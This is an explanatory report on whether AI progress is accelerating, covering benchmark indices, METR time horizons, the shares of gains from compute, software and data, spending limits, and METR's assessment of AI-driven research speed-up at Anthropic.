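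The first prediction had a mixed result. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos as four hours, which is below Todd's mark. But Opus 4.6 had managed only about one hour, so the horizon doubled twice in two months, when the recent trend would have given about half a doubling. Mythos was well ahead of trend on software tasks, even if not on the broader index. The models that followed did not continue the jump. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend, although it was a cheaper model from a different line. GPT-6 Astra was close to the public trend five months later.

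The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes that progress is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump in capability at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He rejects that explanation because of Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took into account.

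### The newest models

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores in November, as Kelly Hong of Epoch notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). If the top ECI score has kept rising by 14 points a year since GPT-6 Astra, it should be about 169 at the end of November. A score several points higher would be the first sign of a faster public trend, though one model would not settle the question, just as Mythos did not.

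Fable 5.2 scores 65 on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That lead depends on using Fable's highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, it ties with its rivals at 62, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in its index, so scores from different versions can't be combined into a single trend.

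The ranking varies by subject too. On Epoch's software benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, but it set a record of 170 in mathematics. If Epoch gave mathematics more weight, Astra would seem a bigger advance.

None of these scores accounts for falling costs. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work. In those results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released only about eleven weeks earlier, at less than a third of the cost. The pace of progress could look different if measured by the price of a given level of ability instead of by the highest score.

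### Does "faster" depend on the scale?

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability* (2026). Benchmarks are fairly good at showing which of two models is better, but they can't show by how much. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but nobody knows whether a rise from 140 to 150 on the ECI is as large as a rise from 150 to 160. Without equal steps, there is no fact about whether capability is growing steadily or speeding up.

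A ranking of models fits any scale that keeps them in the same order. If the best model scores 130, 140, 150 and 160 in four successive years, the top score rises steadily. Relabeling those scores 10, 20, 40 and 80 would preserve the order but make the growth look explosive.

For the two main measures of capability, Naam reports a rule of thumb that every five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. The same progress therefore looks like a straight line in ECI points and a steep upward curve in hours. Lewis considers it absurd to treat the hours as a direct measure of capability. The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so on that reading a single version update would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5.

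One reply is that the time horizon does not need a theory of intelligence, because employers pay for work by the hour and care how long a task a model can take over, whatever that indicates about the model. Lewis responds that the time people need may rise exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, each doubling of the horizon could be an equal step in ability.

Even if he is right, the break in 2024 remains. When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, progress has sped up whether it is measured in hours or in doublings. The scale could account for the break only if it were distorted over exactly the range of ability that the best models have crossed since 2024.

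Lewis thinks the ECI may have bent upwards because the tests changed. In the example of the three models, model 3 was 2.2 units above model 2. If the harder benchmark had an α of 2 instead of 1, the same scores would mean a gap of only 1.1. Epoch's procedure does estimate α, but it has to assume that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve. If they don't, a change in the tests could have bent the ECI upwards. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of them also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models.

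METR's tasks also come from different collections. The easiest quarter are mostly tiny software actions that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another collection. The time horizon began to rise faster at about the point where the best models moved from the first kind to the second. A long task requires many small actions to go right in succession, so a slight improvement in each can greatly raise the chance of finishing. WeirdML, the measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, is a single benchmark without this kind of division. Lewis admits that his evidence is far from conclusive, but it weakens the claim that the ECI and the time horizon independently confirm each other.

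Epoch's separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models are partial evidence against the idea that the scale is simply stretched above a certain level. Stretching would make progress appear faster for any model above that level, reasoning or not, yet non-reasoning models have advanced by only 6 points a year. The gap between the two groups could still arise if newer tests favour what reasoning models do best.

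The objection casts as much doubt on the steady rate since 2024 as on the break. Benchmark designers try to make tests on which current models get different scores. If models began to improve faster and designers responded with tests that covered a wider range of difficulty, the index could keep rising in a straight line. The ECI's straight line is therefore stronger evidence about performance on the available benchmarks than about anything more general.

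### The 50% bar and ordinary work

Critics object to the time horizon because a model gets credit for tasks it fails half the time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the 50% level arbitrary and argues that unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI. Todd puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14 hours at 50% (an estimate from before METR's correction) but about one hour at 80%. If METR's curve kept its shape, the horizon at 95% would be about three minutes. METR has not measured the 95% horizon, and the curve may fit poorly at such short lengths, but that horizon is closer to what users need to know when mistakes have serious consequences.

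The required success rate matters less for judging whether progress is accelerating. Nathan Witkin, who criticizes METR's method in *Against the METR graph*, acknowledges that the 80% horizon has risen at a similar rate to the 50% one. If the curve of success rate against task length stays equally steep from one model to the next, the horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor. But Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend at 50% and on or slightly below it at 80%, so whether progress looked fast in early 2026 depended partly on which rate was used. Marcus also points out that a stricter rate leaves more room before horizons exceed the range of METR's tasks. Mythos's 80% horizon of four hours was well within that range when its 50% horizon no longer was.

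In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that the hours are arbitrary. The time needed to count the words in a passage, for instance, depends mostly on its length. They believe one reasonable set of tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another 20 minutes. This is a strong objection to saying that a model can do "four-hour work", but a weaker one to a doubling time, which would stay the same if a different set of tasks made every horizon ten times shorter. The doubling time would change only if the choice of tasks affected newer models more than older ones.

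That could well be true if developers train models mainly on the kind of work that METR tests. A computer scores all of the original tasks, none requires cooperation with other agents, and few penalise a single mistake. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. Horizons have grown exponentially in many of them, but the data are cruder, and a rough exponential over a few years can't show whether the rate has changed.

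Horizons measured on ordinary work inside the AI companies are much shorter. Using data that Google and OpenAI published, Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

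The results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) look more favourable at a lower success threshold. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Since the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is fast progress, but the period is too short to show acceleration, and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work as the tools improved.

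Progress is even harder to track over time when success is a matter of judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not find any of them useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were still graded "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. A few grades a year apart show improvement, but it takes at least three comparable measurements over time to tell whether that improvement is getting faster.

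## How much of the gain comes from compute, algorithms and data

Developers can improve a model by finding better methods or by training it on more chips. Recent gains from better methods are evidence that knowledge is accumulating, while those from more chips mainly show how fast companies have raised their budgets. The available estimates attribute a large share of the gains to each but disagree widely about the proportions, and some of the apparent progress in methods depends on the extra chips.

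### Effective compute

Researchers compare the two contributions with a quantity they call effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × software efficiency

If software efficiency triples, the same amount of training compute gives a result that used to take three times as much. "Software" here includes training data as well as algorithms.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so logarithms give each factor's share of its growth. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If software efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and training compute accounts for log 5 ÷ log 15, or about 59%, of the growth. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, training compute's share is about 47%.

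| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from compute | Share from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 70% | 30% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% | 41% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% | 53% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% | 59% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 29% | 71% |

Compute has grown through both higher spending and cheaper chips. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together these roughly account for the fivefold growth in compute. Cheaper chips, like better software, come from accumulated knowledge, though in another industry. If software efficiency triples each year, bigger budgets account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute, cheaper chips for about 15% and software for about 40%.

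Training compute can account for a large share of the growth in capability without causing that growth to accelerate. If training compute has grown at a steady rate since 2020, it can't explain why capability began to rise faster in 2024, and METR found that it did not cause Anthropic's more recent acceleration either. Suppose the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that software efficiency was tripling each year before 2024. For the ECI to rise 90% faster with no change in compute growth, software efficiency would have had to grow more than 30-fold a year. A more likely explanation is that some of the gain came from compute the formula leaves out, especially the compute that reasoning models use while answering.

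### Why the estimates of software progress disagree

Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they infer it from the capability, release date and training compute of existing models, though companies often keep the compute secret. Anson Ho, who reviewed the estimates in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, describes two main ways to estimate it.

One way to measure gains in training efficiency is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and calculate how fast the compute needed fell. This is simple, but a few unusual models can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

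The other is to fit a statistical model to the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took capability scores calculated in the same way as the ECI and used the equation

C = k × ln F + b

- C is a model's capability.
- F is its training compute.
- k is how much capability rises with compute.
- b is the quality of the software.

They estimated k from families of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. For each frontier model, they then subtracted the capability that compute could explain, which left b. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. Total capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so by this estimate software supplied a little over half of the gain.

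The weak point is k, which is based on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain from software, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold gain. With statistical uncertainty, the range runs from 1 to 50. The method counts any progress that compute doesn't explain as software progress, so a small drop in k makes software progress look much faster. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from every model with known training compute, the yearly gain fell to 2.7-fold. But that version probably understates software progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, and the fit attributes some of the software's effect to compute.

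In an earlier paper, from 2024, a team led by Ho estimated the gain at threefold a year. The team assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating.

The highest well-known estimate differs from the others because it measures how fast developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. Aaron Scher calculated it in 2025 and got a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because developers can distil stronger models that already exist. Newer models also often use more compute per answer, which makes their training look more efficient than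 it was.

One critic argued that Scher's result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people believe made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute and would therefore be easy to beat. Scher recalculated without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic also objected that the same method gives anything from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level of capability chosen. That objection still stands, so no single figure from the method deserves much confidence.

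People inside the companies know their own compute budgets, but they publish less of their reasoning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the software gain was about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects that this estimate involves double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold software gain, although they have only made the new chips as useful as the old ones. Multiplying that gain by the growth in compute would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and he is guessing at what Amodei counted.

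Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Across that range, if training compute grows fivefold a year, its share of the gain could be from 29% to 70%.

### The case for better data

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency from algorithms seems too large. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient. But both use the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, and the differences between them don't seem nearly big enough to explain such a gain.

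Ho therefore argues in his Epoch AI post that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they filter heavily and add text that other models generated for training. DistilBERT, an early example of training on another model's outputs (distillation), kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so part of the saving comes from how the compute is counted.

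In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument by training small models on different combinations of published model designs and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Combining the newest data with the newest design gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

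These proportions may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones can learn from messy data and may do worse if heavy filtering means training on the same pages many times. Better designs also made it possible to train very large models, a benefit that tests on small models can't show.

Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, gives data a smaller role. The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the dataset and the approximate size of the model, so contestants can't gain from better data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates that efficiency still improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for data. He thinks part of the data gain came from using data better. GPT-2's developers repeated a small dataset many times, whereas people who reproduce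 the model today train once on a larger one. He estimates the gain from data quality alone at perhaps two- to fourfold over the period.

Byrnes breaks down one case. Training nanochat, a current program that matches GPT-2's performance, costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. The last three multiply to 100, or a little under twofold a year. Nobody has checked the individual factors, but the example shows how several moderate improvements can combine to produce a large fall in cost.

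If data matters this much, software progress comes partly from spending. Companies can buy examples from human experts, pay for environments in which models practise tasks, and use their own models to write training text. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data. Later researchers can build on better ways of filtering text, but buying twice as many expert examples doesn't produce a new method.

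Filtering also draws on a limited supply of text, since most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same collection of web pages, which can only be refined so much. New text and practice tasks may relieve the shortage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that limits on data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but probably not stop it. Algorithms may also be regaining importance. Millidge sees signs of this in reinforcement learning and in recent changes to network designs and optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights.

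### When better algorithms need more compute

The split between compute and software assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some methods save more as models get bigger. For example, a design might be 10 times as efficient as its predecessor in a small training run and 100 times as efficient in a much larger one. If a company adopts the design for small runs and then buys enough chips for the larger one, it will record another tenfold gain in software efficiency even though its methods haven't changed.

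In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to test whether gains from better algorithms grow with scale. Most improvements raised efficiency less than twofold each, and their benefit did not seem to grow with scale. But the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), at a modest standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that the switch to early Transformers raised efficiency about 350-fold.

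Gundlach and colleagues found one other improvement that grows with scale. Until 2022, developers tended to make their models too large for the amount of data they trained them on. Correcting this made little difference to small training runs but gave large ones a gain of about 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets. Measured in logarithms, the two improvements made up 88% of the total gain the researchers could account for between 2012 and 2023, which was about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

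The measured rate of software progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" models, which activate only part of the network for each input. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. But they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of the same period, so measured against that baseline the growth rate is zero.

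There is no single right way to divide credit for the 350-fold gain between the people who invented the Transformer and the companies that bought the chips, because the gain depended on both. The chips would have achieved far less without the Transformer, which would itself have been worth perhaps a factor of ten without the chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the size of the effect with numbers from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold, or about half as many doublings, if compute had stayed fixed at a low level.

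The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the LSTM results have to be extrapolated to training runs about 100,000 times larger. The study did not test changes in data or cover reasoning models. Ho notes in his Epoch AI post that capability rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that need scale.

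Software progress won't necessarily be slow in future. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may make some previously useless methods worthwhile. If so, researchers with today's much larger computers might find more improvements than they would expect from the record on smaller ones, even if compute then stopped growing.

### If spending growth slows

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have driven much of the recent gain, but performance tends to rise only with the logarithm of the compute used for them, so each equal step takes several times as much compute as the last. Companies could afford the first steps because they started from small amounts of compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, another tenfold increase in it would require multiplying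 the whole budget several times over.

The growth of training budgets supports his concern. If they keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $500 million today would give way to one that costs about $21 billion in three years and $75 billion in four. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year for a while if companies run their chips for longer or devote a larger share of them to a single model, but neither can continue indefinitely.

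Data centres show a similar gap. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million, about 2.5 times as much, by January 2028, a little over a year from now. Developers could train one model across several sites, so the size of the largest site is not a firm limit on training compute.

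The main reply to Ord is that a large increase in compute is already coming. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 is already under construction, and Epoch AI thinks training compute and costs can keep growing until 2030. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the race to scale up pretraining isn't over, despite the disappointment that followed GPT-4.5 in 2025. By one rough estimate, models pretrained on 2024's hardware used 8 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, and two-gigawatt systems could raise that to about 900 times between 2028 and 2030. On this view, the slowdown comes in the 2030s, unless AI companies are earning roughly a trillion dollars a year by then.

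Capability has so far kept rising at its recent rate, but that is not evidence against a forecast about 2027. If training budgets stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would still raise training compute by about 49% a year. If software efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, a slowdown of about 45% on a logarithmic scale. If software efficiency instead grew sixfold each year, the slowdown would be about 36%.

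Those figures assume that software improves as fast as before. Its progress might also slow, because some methods work well only at large scale and because researchers would have less additional compute for experiments. If software efficiency also doubled only half as often, growth in effective compute would slow by more than 60% in either case. If the ECI followed effective compute, it would then rise by about 5 points a year instead of 14.

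## How much AI has sped up model development at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build the models, because their employees use new models before anyone else. Only these companies know how much compute, hiring and AI use went into each advance. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to records of this kind. METR concluded in its report of 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

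### What METR could examine

METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the speedup was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress from accelerating further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff effort at about two and a half full-time people.

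Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and staff numbers, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its spending on running AI agents. They also saw internal surveys and documents about research that models had done on their own, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

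METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. But METR relied on Anthropic's own test results. Markus Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It saw sample tasks and answers, so it could have noticed gross errors in the scores, but it could not rerun the tests.

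### The benchmark estimate

METR produced several estimates, which are easy to confuse because most of them are close to 2.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other assumptions about the difficulty of benchmark tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
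| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

As with the ECI, gaining a constant number of points a year is already compound growth, so a rate 1.9 times as high means that growth has accelerated. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had in the previous two.

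Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (a company publishes a system card with a model to describe its abilities and risks). METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October 2026. METR knew them only as Models 2, 3 and 4.

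The earlier evidence depended heavily on Claude Mythos Preview, so the new models help test whether Mythos was a one-off. If it was, later models should have fallen back towards the old trend line. Brinsa reports that the unreleased models instead made a lasting change look more plausible. But three models that one company trained within a few months probably share many methods, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results.

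Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR used the day most Anthropic employees gained access, which puts these models on the same timeline as the ones Anthropic later released. If an analyst instead used launch dates for old models and internal dates for new ones, and launches came two months after internal access, 12 months of progress would appear to take ten. Progress would look 20% faster even if its pace hadn't changed.

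The 95% interval also understates the uncertainty. It covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies among the tasks in a benchmark. That assumption matters when models get most tasks right. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 90% in one year and from 90% to 99% in the next. With the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses for the ECI, the second gain in capability is 9% larger than the first. If the difficulty of the tasks followed a normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard tasks, the second gain would be 18% smaller, and the same scores would show a slowdown instead of an acceleration.

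METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied this assumption, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Each estimate also has a margin of error. So although the benchmark scores favour a large acceleration, they can't by themselves rule out a very small one.

### Why the figure is lower for all developers

When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that their scores overstate what their models can do.

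The estimated speedup depends on which explanation is right. Suppose, for example, that the best score now rises by 21 points a year, and that there are two estimates of how fast it used to rise, 11 and 15 points a year. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast by the first estimate and 1.4 times as fast by the second. If Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, 15 is closer to the true earlier rate, so 1.4 is the better estimate of the speedup. If competitors had raised their scores by training for the tests, 15 is too high and 1.9 is better. New benchmarks that no developer had prepared for could help settle this if someone also ran them on the older models.

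Anthropic's early progress may also really have been slow. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low, and the company had been behind its competitors on the public ECI. In that case, the 1.9 figure could be correct for Anthropic, but part of the increase would come from catching up with competitors.

Even a 1.4-fold acceleration is more than the public scores show. If the public ECI had risen by 14 points a year until October 2025 and 1.4 times as fast after that, the best score would have reached about 170 by September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored 166 or 167. The comparison is rough because the two indices don't use identical tests, but it suggests that the 1.4 estimate also depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only when these internal models are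 counted. METR had no such access to other companies' models, so the newest part of the combined trend would depend largely on a single company's models.

### METR's overall judgement

Before the assessment, METR's staff had reasons to doubt that Anthropic could speed up this much. Research gets harder over time, and progress depends heavily on adding compute, so a large acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input. Most of those who worked on the project changed their minds. The rest of the team did not all agree, and even those who estimated a doubling gave a wide margin of error.

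The judgement is partly based on the AECI, so the 2 isn't independent evidence for the 1.9. It also draws on the interviews and on internal data that readers can't see. METR limits the judgement to "well-specified tasks", which have clear criteria for success. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work, where its own staff have found models much less useful.

METR says its estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, or because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical usefulness. METR did not publish a calculation that combines these reasons into a single probability.

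### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this leaves other explanations open. The finding doesn't show whether compute for experiments grew faster. Anthropic could also have moved compute to a stage of training where it was more effective. METR could check this because it saw compute figures for each area of training, but readers can't. Even steady growth in compute can produce faster progress if a new method becomes more valuable as models get larger, as the Transformer did.

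METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate is subjective, and METR describes it as substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without the additional help from AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the rate has tripled and AI's share is still 80%, AI made progress 2.1 times as fast. If the rate is only 1.3 times the old one and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI sped up progress by about 13%.

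The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. In one that Brinsa describes, a researcher recalled that implementing a single idea once took one or two days, so some experiments were never worth the trouble. With AI, people now try far more ideas. METR heard that models speed up research mainly as assistants, though there were early signs of them working on their own. METR gave little weight to informal staff polls reporting a 12-fold gain in individual productivity.

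Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR reaches a similar conclusion from Anthropic's code. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful as before, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done. That condition is doubtful because AI-written code may be longer or worse than what people wrote. Some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with his conclusion. His estimate is for individual researchers, and the company as a whole may not speed up by the same factor.

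Hiring is the main alternative explanation for the speed-up. Another researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's employees had no consensus about AI's share. The research equation gives a rough estimate of how much hiring would have been needed. If λ is 0.75, doubling the rate of progress through hiring alone requires at least 2.5 times as many researchers as the company would have had on its earlier growth path. Frontier companies were already doubling or tripling their staff every year, so this would take extraordinary recruitment on top of that growth. Raising progress by only 20% requires about 28% more researchers, which is much more plausible. The calculation is compatible with METR's split between AI and other causes, but nobody has measured λ at Anthropic, and the public report doesn't include the company's staff numbers.

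METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. This is plausible because AI tools were less helpful then. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outsider's assessment from before the Mythos announcement, estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026. Engineering is only part of research, so this could not have doubled the whole company's pace.

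But if something other than AI started the acceleration in 2025 and AI is responsible for most of it now, either the other causes have faded or progress has kept speeding up as AI added to their effect. The main estimate of 1.9 compares growth before and after a single date, so it doesn't show whether progress was only slightly faster at first and more than twice as fast by October 2026. METR's evidence that some growth rates have risen again recently would fit a continuing rise, but the public data contain too few models to confirm it. The estimate of AI's share therefore relies much more on METR's judgement than the finding that progress accelerated does.

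### No bottleneck in sight for a year

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. For this reason, and because returns were not strongly diminishing, it saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate further.

METR considered the period to about October 2027, which covers most of the first year in which Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown. METR had a better view of one company's plans than Ord did, and its finding is some evidence against an early slowdown at that company. The finding has no bearing on whether companies can keep raising their budgets into the 2030s. A shortage could also slow progress without stopping it.

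METR has little confidence in this part of the assessment. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, which suggests that more data might have changed it again. Readers also have the least information about this part, because Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version.

### Anthropic's own risk reports

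Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. So in its public risk reports in 2026, the company discussed whether AI had doubled the speed of its research.

In a May review of the first of these reports, from February, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, although earlier METR research had shown that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly. It had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research long before automating all of it. METR's later findings at Anthropic fit that possibility, since employees still direct the research and use models mainly as assistants.

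Anthropic's public report in August said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

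"Not yet" was a defensible description of a central estimate slightly below 2, but it implied a gap from the threshold that the data could not establish, because METR's margin of error was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

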